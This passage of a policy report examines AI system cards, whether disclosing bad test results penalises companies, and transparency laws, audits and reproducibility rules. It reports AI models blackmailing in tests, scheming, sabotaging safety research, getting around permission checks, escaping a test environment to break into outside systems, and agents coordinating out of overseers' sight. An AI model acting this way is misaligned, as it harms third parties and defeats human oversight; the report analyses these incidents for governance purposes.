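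The June order also shows that testing a model doesn't guarantee that the results reach the person making the decision. Anthropic said the US government had helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Anthropic didn't say which agency took part, and the government hasn't shown whether or how those tests affected the order. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so its staff would have been an obvious group to consult.

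Lawmakers, foreign governments and the public can read a system card on the day of release, but they learn about a confidential test only if someone tells them. The four House members, for example, had to write a letter to ask about evidence that another branch of government might have had.

### Is there a better example in Britain or the EU?

Documented cases of a British or EU official basing a decision on a particular passage in a system card are hard to find. The closest example is the work of the UK's AI Security Institute, which mostly supplies findings to the cards rather than using theirs. Anthropic said the institute also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

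For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card includes the institute's finding that Mythos 5 was more likely than earlier models to continue sabotaging safety research. It also includes the institute's warning that the set-up was artificial.

Because the result was public, Simula's reviewers could challenge Anthropic's executive summary, and their readers could look up the condition that Simula had left out. If the institute had reported the result only to ministers and Anthropic, outsiders could not have checked Anthropic's summary or Simula's.

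## Does publishing bad news cost a company more than silence?

A company that publishes an embarrassing test result gives reporters, rivals and lawmakers something to use against it that they don't have against a company that got the same result and kept quiet. This disadvantage is a disclosure penalty, and if it is large, companies will learn to report less. The blackmail story looks like an example. An Anthropic researcher said that all the leading models resorted to blackmail, but the first headlines were about Claude because Anthropic had published its result.

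Silence can also damage a company's reputation, since a fault may come out some other way and make the company look dishonest as well as careless. Suppose a company loses 10 points of goodwill if it admits a fault and 30 if someone else reveals it. Keeping quiet then loses less goodwill on average as long as the chance of discovery is below one in three. These numbers are invented, but critics can make disclosure more attractive by going easier on companies that admit faults, coming down harder on companies that hide them, or getting better at finding hidden faults.

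### Why cards might get worse

In a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one writer predicts that system cards will get worse by default, mainly because companies will have more to hide. As models become more dangerous, a company that wants to call the risk low will have to mislead its readers more. Governments will also be more willing to intervene, so an honest card could lead to an order to slow down just when the company least wants to fall behind. The writer thinks companies will then have reasons to withhold information from the public, governments and even their own employees.

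Other reasons are more mundane. Companies may let AI models write the cards when the models are barely good enough, so that people rely on them and miss their mistakes. Outside reviewers will have less time, and companies will base more of their arguments on trade secrets. The writer also expects companies to run more tests on early versions of a model instead of the released one. ARC already tested early versions of GPT-4 in 2023, and Apollo tested an early Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

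The post acknowledges that some forces could work against its prediction. AI could help companies run more experiments and read more transcripts, and companies may try harder as the cards come to matter more. The post offers no measurements to show which forces will be stronger, so its prediction rests on the argument about incentives.

The proposed remedy is more outside scrutiny. Reviewers should check whether a card's conclusions follow from its evidence, ask the people who built a test what they think of the results, and praise what the company does well. Criticism alone could backfire. The writer thinks a shoddy card is better than none, so a company that publishes one shouldn't face more hostility than a company that publishes nothing.

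The advice is therefore to pair each criticism with pressure on a less open rival. If a company admits to a mistake in training, for example, a critic should object to the mistake, then name a competitor that hasn't disclosed whether it did the same and call on that company to answer.

*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains an earlier version of this idea. Apollo had found so much scheming in an early version of Opus 4 that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version. A reader of the system card thought it strange that Anthropic hadn't brought Apollo back to test the final model, but called it "far worse" that no other company admitted the risks or took reasonable precautions.

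Pairing one company's disclosure with a rival's silence also has a weakness. The silence is a little suspicious, because a company with clean results has every reason to publish them, but the rival may never have run the tests. Critics who treat its silence as proof of guilt are assuming test results that may not exist.

### What happened after the break-ins

Two disclosures in July 2026 were a harder test of this question than any bad score in a system card. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident" at Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. On July 30, it reported that three Claude models had reached the internet from a testing partner's environment and broken into the systems of three outside organisations, according to CFO Dive. The models used simple methods, such as guessing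 weak passwords.

One company's disclosure prompted another's, the opposite of what a strong penalty would produce. But Anthropic found the break-ins only because it checked its old test records. A company that expects punishment can avoid bad news without lying to anyone by leaving its own records unchecked.

Representative Lori Trahan called for hearings on the day of Anthropic's announcement and wrote, "We can't run AI safety on the honor system." Twenty-nine House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and 22 wrote to Anthropic on August 10 (Rozen, 2026, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, Reuters).

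The lawmakers' letter to Anthropic had 17 numbered questions, several of them based on the company's own account. Anthropic had disclosed that Claude "tried and failed" to get real money, so the lawmakers asked what it had tried and how close it came. Anthropic had blamed the test set-up rather than the models' values, because the models had apparently believed that the internet access was simulated. The lawmakers cited Anthropic's own research, which had found that a model's written reasoning often omits what is driving its behaviour, and asked what other evidence the company had.

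The lawmakers' questions showed much closer reading than Dunn's question about a "chief engineer" at the 2025 hearing. They also show why a cautious lawyer might advise a company to publish less, since each detail led to another question. The lawmakers even asked whether Anthropic had learned of the break-ins only because OpenAI's disclosure led it to check.

Some of the questions lawmakers asked OpenAI were based on outside reports rather than the company's own disclosures. The House members cited a Reuters report that monitoring had been disconnected during earlier tests. In September, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked about reports that OpenAI's agents had used public websites to coordinate with each other. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked about the breach OpenAI had disclosed, but his letter came seven weeks later. Rozen reported the letter as one of the reactions to an Anthropic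 researcher who had just quit and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly. It is hard to say how much of the letter was due to the disclosure.

EU fines could cost the companies more. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information in October. In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations. These could begin that month or in January, and the maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether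 the Act covers these incidents.

At first sight, this looks like a penalty for disclosure. The two companies that disclosed got the letters and the requests, and Rozen mentions no House letter asking Google, Meta or xAI whether they had searched their test records. Sending one would have been an easy way to follow the LessWrong writer's advice.

This is weaker evidence against publishing than it first appears. Breaking into other organisations' systems is serious, and officials would probably have reacted at least as strongly if a victim had revealed it. Officials also mostly wanted more disclosure, so a company could reasonably conclude that it had said too little. The House members complained that Anthropic hadn't released its logs. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story, says the AI Office sent its requests after deciding that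 the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

So far, the disclosures have led to bad publicity, a lot of paperwork and the risk of a fine. The export-control order in June hurt Anthropic more, but the company says it followed a jailbreak that someone else had shared with the government.

Both companies also had a great deal to lose when they disclosed the break-ins in July, because they had announced in June that they had confidentially filed to go public. They may have disclosed the break-ins anyway because they expected the penalty to be small. They may also have expected the victims to find out, or their lawyers may have thought that hiding a serious incident from future shareholders was the greater risk.

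### What silence cost in 2025

The year before, several companies had published system cards late or not at all. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Google was slow to release a card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, and that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. The pressure led Google to publish a report, but it lacked detail and did worst of the three that Reed and colleagues graded. OpenAI also drew criticism for releasing models before their cards, then published GPT-5's card on launch day that August.

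xAI went further and released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no card at all. The year before, it had joined other companies in a commitment to disclose its models' capabilities and risks. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless", as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Willison listed the missing card among his reasons for developers not to trust the model.

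xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated August 20, showed what readers had been missing. On the text questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, Grok 4 scored 60% through the API and 71% in the web version, against 22% for human experts. xAI called biology its area of highest concern and said it had added filters against biological weapons. In a test of whether models lie under pressure, called MASK, Grok 4 lied 43% of the time.

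Publishing didn't end the criticism of xAI. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* described the card as disappointing and the accompanying safety framework as much worse. The framework allowed xAI to deploy a model as long as it lied on fewer than half of the MASK questions, so Grok 4 passed. This criticism was more useful to the public than the earlier criticism of xAI's silence, because critics now had a specific threshold to argue about.

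xAI has published much longer cards since then. Campsie and colleagues counted Grok 4.6 as the first Grok model with an extensive card, but the change was more gradual than that. xAI published xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) in April, covering malicious use and loss of control. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) followed in July and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) in August.

| Model | Date of card | Approximate length | Pages on safety tests and safeguards |
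|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 8 pages | 6 |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 22 pages | 8 |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 40 pages | 11 |

Most of the added pages are about what the models can do. xAI states in both of the longer cards that their primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities. Page counts are a crude measure because the later cards have more charts, but the safety material has grown much more slowly than the cards as a whole.

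The improvement may also have come from legal requirements, which would lead a company to publish whether or not it was criticized. The Grok 4 card mentions customers in the EU, and xAI (2025) wrote in December that its updated safety framework complied with California's transparency law.

Publishing doesn't always earn a company credit, either. The news site Forkast complained about the "continued absence of a formal model card" in its coverage of Grok 4.6, although xAI's card is dated August 12. Either the card came out after the article or the reporter missed it.

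The Grok cards also contain a small example of a commercial penalty for disclosure. A month after Anthropic disclosed the invisible limits on Fable 5, xAI advertised its own policy in the Grok 4.5 card: "We never silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models." xAI didn't name Anthropic, but the timing and wording make the target fairly obvious. But developers had objected to the hidden limits themselves, and they would hardly have objected less if they had discovered them on their own.

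Readers can spot a missing system card much more easily than a missing finding, and they can't criticise a company for leaving out a test they have never heard of. The reaction to Grok 4 therefore gives companies a reason to publish something, but not necessarily to include their worst results.

### The Transparency Index

The broadest measure of company openness fell in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of their training data to the effects of their models on the economy. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

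Scores fell by 2 points for Amazon, 5 for Anthropic, 6 for Google, 14 for OpenAI, 29 for Meta and 37 for the French company Mistral. Some of this reflected an actual drop in disclosure. Meta, for instance, published no technical report for its flagship model, Llama 4.

But the 2024 and 2025 scores aren't directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and made several existing ones harder to satisfy. It also scored four companies for the first time, and all four finished in the bottom half. In 2024, every company sent in a report on its own practices, sometimes with information it had never published. In 2025, the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI.

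The index is also an indirect test of the disclosure penalty, because most of the information it covers isn't bad news. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use. Copyright lawsuits and competition could explain much of that secrecy. Companies tended to report tests of capabilities and risks, but usually without enough detail for anyone to repeat them.

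Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid ranking particularly low but have little incentive to rank high. This fits the events of 2025, when companies drew complaints for missing cards but gained little from publishing thorough ones.

The gap in transparency between IBM and xAI is harder to explain if publishing bad news heavily penalises every company. Stanford HAI attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency. The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses, whose purchasing departments may ask for documentation, so openness may well help their sales.

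### Longer cards and separate reports

Anthropic, the company that discloses the most, has kept publishing longer system cards, which suggests that disclosure hasn't hurt it badly. Its card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had 120 pages in May 2025. The Opus 4.6 card had 212 pages in February 2026, according to *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026), and the Opus 4.7 card had 232, according to 4o4 AI's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had 319 in June, a year after the blackmail headlines.

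Anthropic also publishes separate reports on how its models behave. The changelog in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) links to a February 10 report on the risk of sabotage by that model. Anthropic published its 186-page August risk report four days after the House Democrats sent their letter. In the report, it raised the alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. It also revealed two unreleased successors to Mythos 5, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports. Anthropic must have written most of the report before the letter arrived, but it still published it afterward.

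This is good evidence that any penalty for publishing bad news is too weak to stop Anthropic from doing so. It is weaker evidence about other companies, because Anthropic presents itself as unusually concerned with safety and may gain customers and staff by being open.

A long card isn't necessarily candid, either. Simula complained that the executive summary of Anthropic's 319-page card left out several worse results. A company that feared bad publicity might well do this, keeping a finding in the card but putting it where few people will look.

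A company might also publish its conclusion but withhold what outsiders need to check it. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that the most important safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce. They use Claude Mythos Preview as an example because they consider its disclosure the most cooperative so far. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outsiders ran their own tests, but key parts of the risk assessment remain redacted and nobody outside the company can rerun the main evaluations. There are legitimate reasons to keep some of this material secret, such as the danger of helping people build weapons.

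One proposed rule for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would have researchers who can't publish their evidence safely show it to reviewers in confidence. Researchers who couldn't do that could still report their claim, but not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release. The rule would make withholding evidence less attractive without punishing anyone for admitting a fault. However, it would apply only to conference papers, and most system cards never go through peer review.

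### How to tell the two penalties apart

Most of the evidence doesn't separate the penalty for disclosing bad news from the penalty for the conduct disclosed. For example, lawmakers wrote to Anthropic after it reported that its models had broken into three organisations. Working out how much of their anger was due to the report would require knowing how they would have reacted if one of the victims had revealed the break-in instead.

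A company can be sued over its AI model's output without having admitted any fault. In November 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, xAI's parent company, over sexualised images made with Grok. They allege that the company knowingly failed to block such images while advertising strong protections (O'Shei, 2026, *State lawsuits target missing guardrails in Grok*). The Virginia filing cites an outside group's estimate that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in ten days, including roughly 23,000 depicting children. Outsiders could count these images because they were on a public social network, so the case is a poor guide to faults that appear only in private tests, which companies are most tempted to keep quiet about.

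A better comparison would take incidents of similar severity and record when the company found out, who made each incident public and what followed, including official inquiries, fines, news stories, cancelled contracts and, for listed companies, changes in the share price. If companies that reported their own faults suffered more than those exposed by victims, journalists or former employees, that would be evidence of a penalty for disclosing. If they suffered less, disclosing would be the better policy once discovery was likely.

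The list would still leave out the faults that companies successfully kept secret. Confidential incident reports to a regulator could fill part of this gap. Researchers could compare them with the companies' public statements to see whether companies were more likely to withhold the kinds of incident that had previously brought a rival bad press.

Researchers could isolate the public's reaction by showing people the same break-in and varying whether the company or the victim had revealed it. Some participants would also read that a competitor had refused to say whether its models had done anything similar. If those participants judged the open company less harshly than the others did, the result would support the LessWrong writer's advice to pair criticism with pressure on rivals.

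The easiest data to collect is in the cards. Someone could list every test in a company's cards since 2023, mark the ones that led to hostile headlines, and check which still appeared in the cards for later releases. Companies also drop tests for good reasons, such as every model getting a perfect score, so the comparison would need tests of similar age and difficulty that attracted no attention. If the tests that led to hostile headlines disappeared sooner, companies would probably be learning to disclose less.

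## Can published cards govern the companies that write them?

Companies began publishing system cards by choice, but governments now rely on them. California's law on advanced AI requires companies to publish how they assess the danger of their models, and largely leaves it to others to respond. It doesn't define which models are too dangerous to release. American lawmakers have required similar disclosures about food, pollution and company accounts for decades, so there is some evidence about when this approach works.

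### How disclosure is supposed to work

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) examines eight American disclosure systems and describes the chain of events that each depends on. A law makes a company publish new information. The people who could use the information notice it, understand it and change what they do. The company then has to notice that change, work out the reason for it and improve its product.

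Disclosure can fail at any step. If a sugary cereal sells badly after its maker has to label it, the maker may blame a rival's advertising and leave the recipe unchanged. Disclosure can also change behaviour without helping. Shoppers might use a label to pick cookies that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, which doesn't lower their risk of heart disease.

People are most likely to use information that helps them get something they already want, reaches them as they decide and is easy to understand. Fung and colleagues think companies are similar, responding when customers' reactions threaten their profits or reputation and managers can tell what caused those reactions. Some companies even respond in advance, as when American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution almost a year before their first figures came out.

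### The restaurant grades of Los Angeles

The best-known success story comes from Los Angeles County, where restaurants have had to post a hygiene grade from A to C in the window since 1998. Fung, Graham and Weil (2009), in *What Makes Transparency Work?*, present these grades as a model of useful disclosure because people can read them at a glance from the street.

Jin and Leslie compared inspections, sales tax records and hospital admissions before and after the change in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*. Inspection scores rose by about 5%. Hygiene scores had previously made no difference to a restaurant's revenue, but after the change restaurants with an A took in about 5% more than those with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

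The hospital figure was crucial because scores can also rise if inspectors become more lenient. It was influential too. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) counted nearly 30 places around the world that adopted grades after the study. Officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates the paper found.

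Ho and colleagues then tested that finding with hospital data going back to 1983. Southern California had suffered one of the state's largest salmonella outbreaks shortly before grading began, and cases were already falling. When they applied the original method to Southern Californian counties that hadn't introduced grades, they found nearly the same benefit.

In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion but agreed that admissions hadn't fallen significantly more in Los Angeles than in the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but it can't explain why admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since about 1994.

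Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, but without the hospital result it is harder to rule out lenient inspectors as an explanation for the scores. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge*, a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, adds to the doubt. Fung, Graham and Weil's own Transparency Policy Project acknowledges that Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

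Diners probably responded to the grades, which gave restaurants a reason to want an A. It is unclear whether fewer people fell ill as a result, even though this was close to the easiest case for disclosure.

### The case against relying on disclosure

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) argues that most disclosure laws fail because the method itself is flawed. It works only if lawmakers ask for the right information, companies present it properly, and readers find it, understand it and use it well, and these conditions are rarely all met. The paper also warns that disclosure can displace better regulation, because it looks like a solution and is easy for lawmakers to adopt.

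They also object that each new disclosure competes with all the others for attention. The studies of model cards and the length of system cards give little reason to think AI is an exception.

Most people may not need to read the cards, because reporters and reviewers can do it for them, but those reviewers still need companies to publish some figures. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), a short version of the argument against mandated disclosure published in The Regulatory Review, argues that good intermediaries don't need disclosure laws to do their work. That is true of a magazine that can buy a car and crash it, but only partly true of AI. SecureBio could run its own virology test on o3, but only Anthropic can count how often Mythos 5.1 got around a permission check inside the company, so reviewers can't report that figure unless Anthropic publishes it.

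In *TMI?*, a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's later book, Bubb accepts much of their criticism but rejects a presumption against all disclosure. Some disclosures are meant to push people in a particular direction without teaching them much, so it matters less that readers don't study them. Bubb wants researchers to test which disclosures work. The restaurant dispute shows how hard that can be, even with decades of hospital records.

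Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, raise a different objection that would apply even if everyone read the cards. People can see what is wrong with a system and still be unable to hold anyone accountable. Exposing a problem achieves little if the company isn't ashamed of it and nobody has the power to act. A company can also release so much material that the important part is hard to find. Simula made a milder version of this complaint about the Fable 5 card.

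Kemper and Kolkman (2019) conclude in *Transparent to whom?* that transparency needs a critical audience, meaning people with the interest and ability to question what they see. System cards have such an audience in reviewers like Stein-Perlman and Mowshowitz, but it is small and can't order a company to do anything.

### Where the chain breaks for system cards

In Los Angeles, government inspectors grade every restaurant against the same checklist. AI companies choose their own tests and grade most of them themselves. STREAM would make the descriptions of chemical and biological tests more consistent, but it wouldn't make the tests themselves more consistent.

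The main weakness of using cards to govern companies is probably that readers can do little with the information. A diner who avoids a restaurant with a C for hygiene protects themselves. But a developer who learns that a model could help someone make a biological weapon is unlikely to be the victim, and the model may still be the best one for writing code. The people most at risk may never have used the model, so they can't protect themselves by switching to another. Fung and colleagues found a similar problem with workplace labels on hazardous chemicals, which had little impact partly because workers had few other jobs to choose from.

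A published card is more likely to prompt a company to change when the problem it discloses affects customers directly. Developers' complaints about the invisible limits on Fable 5, for example, soon led Anthropic to make them visible.

For catastrophic risks, the pressure has to come mainly from officials or from the company's concern for its reputation. Neither makes clear what the company should change. After the blackmail headlines, Anthropic could have trained its models to stop blackmailing people, explained the test more clearly or stopped publishing tests like it. Any of these might have reduced the bad publicity, but only the first would have made the models safer. A large disclosure penalty would be very harmful because companies could avoid it by publishing less.

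Companies can also improve the published number without fixing the problem. Under the American pollution law, some manufacturers may have switched to unlisted chemicals, and others merely changed how they estimated their emissions. An AI company could similarly train a model to pass one well-known test.

System cards may have more in common with reports of medical errors than with restaurant grades. Distinguishing a hospital's mistakes from bad luck takes expert judgment, few people witness the mistakes, and most patients ignore hospital report cards. In 2004, Fung and colleagues judged that state laws on reporting medical errors had so far been ineffective.

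### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. According to the California Legislature's analysis, they must publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model. Those with revenue of at least $500 million a year must also publish a safety framework and comply with it.

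Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a company can meet the reporting duty with a system card that contains the required information. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives examples of that information, such as the model's intended uses. Companies may redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security.

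New York's RAISE Act is similar. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that it applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, then signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish and follow safety frameworks, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains, and developers will have to report safety incidents. The state's Department of Financial Services will write and enforce the detailed rules.

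The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models test them using standardised methods. A code of practice sets out more detailed duties for the companies that sign it. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), signatories must keep a safety framework and send each update to the AI Office. This part of the European system doesn't depend on the public reading the framework, because it goes straight to a regulator.

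| Rules | What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a transparency report | Before deploying a new or substantially modified model |
| SB 53 | Publish a materially changed framework, with reasons | Within 30 days |
| SB 53 | Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally | Normally every three months |
| SB 53 | Report a critical safety incident to the state | Within 15 days of discovery |
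| SB 53 | Report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours |
| EU code | Send the AI Office an updated framework, with a changelog | Within five business days |
| EU code | Reassess the framework | At least every 12 months |

The American penalties are small. The California State Assembly's analysis records that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the same cap for each violation in New York. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue. The EU's maximum of 3% would be $15 million for the same company, and it rises with revenue.

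The most visible enforcement so far has also come from Europe, where the AI Office sent inquiries to OpenAI and Anthropic about the July break-ins. New York can't enforce its law until January.

### False statements and alarming tests

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their frameworks. But Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) notes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

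The ban is better suited to punishing lies than weak arguments. The exception probably protects honest mistakes, such as the wrong risk rating in the original Fable 5 summary, and would make it hard to punish a company for a debatable judgment about whether a model had crossed a threshold. The ban also wouldn't obviously apply to a flattering summary of ordinary prompt injection results, since those may have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

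Employees are more likely than outsiders to spot a lie. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that the law protects certain employees who report serious dangers or violations, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous reporting channel. Legislators dropped contractors from these protections before passing the bill.

A company doesn't have to report every alarming test result as an incident. Mayer Brown (2025) lists the kinds of incident that count, including a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to produce it is excluded, so results like those of the blackmail test wouldn't qualify.

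This exclusion makes sense because companies would have a reason to run gentler tests if every frightening result led to an official report. Large developers must still publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments, so an alarming result on biological weapons could appear there, though the company has some choice over how much detail to include.

The July break-ins are a harder case because they began in tests but affected real systems. They don't seem to fit the California list easily. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and the models don't seem to have been trying to deceive Anthropic, which said they had apparently believed the internet access was simulated. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. Under a list like this, the public may still depend on companies to volunteer some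 of the most useful warnings.

The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that "mere transparency is insufficient". SB 53 goes a little further than transparency because it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, but the developers write those frameworks and can change them.

### The changes companies don't announce

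In a system card, a company usually says whether its model has crossed the thresholds in its safety framework. If the company has moved a threshold since the last card, the same verdict can mean something different. Zhu studied how well companies explain such changes, using the frameworks of 12 AI developers. Seven of the developers had published more than one version, and Zhu traced 12 of their revisions commitment by commitment.

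Eight of the revisions came with an account of the changes, such as a changelog or blog post. The other four, all from xAI, had none. Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction.

| How the company's account treated the change | Number of changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Announced it | 140 | 36% |
| Mentioned the commitment or general subject, but not how it had changed | 134 | 34% |
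| Didn't mention it | 118 | 30% |

Under a strict standard, Zhu counts the last two rows together as "silent", which gives the study's main figure of 64%. For example, Google DeepMind once set a threshold at AI "substantially accelerating" research, and gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version referred instead to "historical rates" and gave no number, though the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Readers of a later card would have had no figure to compare with the model's results.

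Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. By the strict standard, 70% of these changes were silent, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Zhu doesn't treat this as proof of concealment, since the people who write changelogs may care most about what they have added.

The strict figure is less certain than the 30%. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disagreements, and Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks. No other person coded the changes independently. When two other Claude models checked a sample, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, but they agreed much more often about whether it had mentioned the change at all. The strict figure also depends on what counts as one change.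 It fell to 49% when Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments.

California's law doesn't seem to have solved the problem. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before it took effect and 67% for the five after, though eight revisions are too few to measure the law's influence. Zhu's explanation is that California's law calls for a justification, and the EU code calls for a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. A company can provide either in general terms without listing every change.

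Zhu proposes making companies list each material change and its direction. They could largely do this with a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. A redline takes almost no work to produce, though it doesn't show which edits matter. Anthropic already publishes redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, which made 86 material changes, 58 of them silent by the strict standard.

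### Outside audits

A redline shows what a company has promised, but not whether it has kept the promise or reported its tests honestly. Auditors could check both. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditors can see and how much they have to trust the company.

The first level matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a minimum for all frontier AI. The second is a near-term goal for the leading companies, and would let auditors see more confidential information and examine the whole company, including its internal use of models. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at the third or fourth level.

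Audits would mainly make the published information more reliable. They would take up staff time and require companies to show outsiders some of their most valuable secrets. There are also too few qualified auditors. A model or its safeguards can change within days, so a one-off audit goes out of date quickly, and someone has to pay for continuous monitoring as well.

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues suggest making auditors declare their financial ties, imposing waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and setting up a body to supervise the auditors. Some of the co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which already test models for AI companies, so they have an interest in the outcome too. This is another reason to have the supervisory body.

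Readers would also need to know what an audit had covered. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations in a standard format. A one-page version, or audit card, at the front of a system card would help with the second link, understanding.

An audit card in the Opus 5.5 system card, for instance, could have set out the limits of METR's testing beside Anthropic's claim that outside tests supported its conclusion about AI research. An audit card would take little work to write, but a careless reader might mistake it for a seal of approval.

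### Reproducibility rules

Readers of an audit have to trust the auditor, but they would need less trust if other researchers could repeat the tests. Two requirements in the conference rules proposed by Vishwarupe and colleagues would also suit system cards.

An inventory of safety claims would list every claim and the evidence someone would need to check it. A statement of scope would specify, for each test, which version of the model the company tested, in what environment, with which tools and human help, and how uncertain the result is. A full statement of scope in the GPT-4 card would have shown how much help the model had in the TaskRabbit test.

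These requirements would help readers understand the results that companies publish and let outsiders check more of them. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that a full inventory for a conference paper would take several hours. A system card contains many more claims, so its inventory would take longer, but this is little work compared with running the tests.

Checking dangerous material confidentially would be much more expensive, because it would need secure facilities, legal agreements and a panel of five to seven independent experts, including staff from government AI institutes. The proposed trial would handle at most five papers per conference cycle, so a panel of that size couldn't keep up with system cards.

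Companies could also avoid the rules by publishing elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that AI companies want the prestige of peer review. That may keep them submitting papers, but a government or a large customer would have to insist on the same rules for system cards.

### Giving someone a reason to act

Better evidence won't change a company's behaviour if nobody acts on it. Two of Brundage and colleagues' recommendations address this problem. Governments could require audits when they buy AI systems, especially for health and defence. They could also decide which AI risks insurers may exclude, and require frontier AI companies that sell to government to have explicit cover.

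A company without a good audit would then lose a contract or pay more for insurance, whether or not the public had read its system card. This is closer to what happened in Los Angeles, where a bad grade cost a restaurant money. Governments might have to pay more and wait longer for the latest models. Officials can also use purchasing power for other purposes, as the Pentagon did when it shut Anthropic out over contract terms rather than test results.
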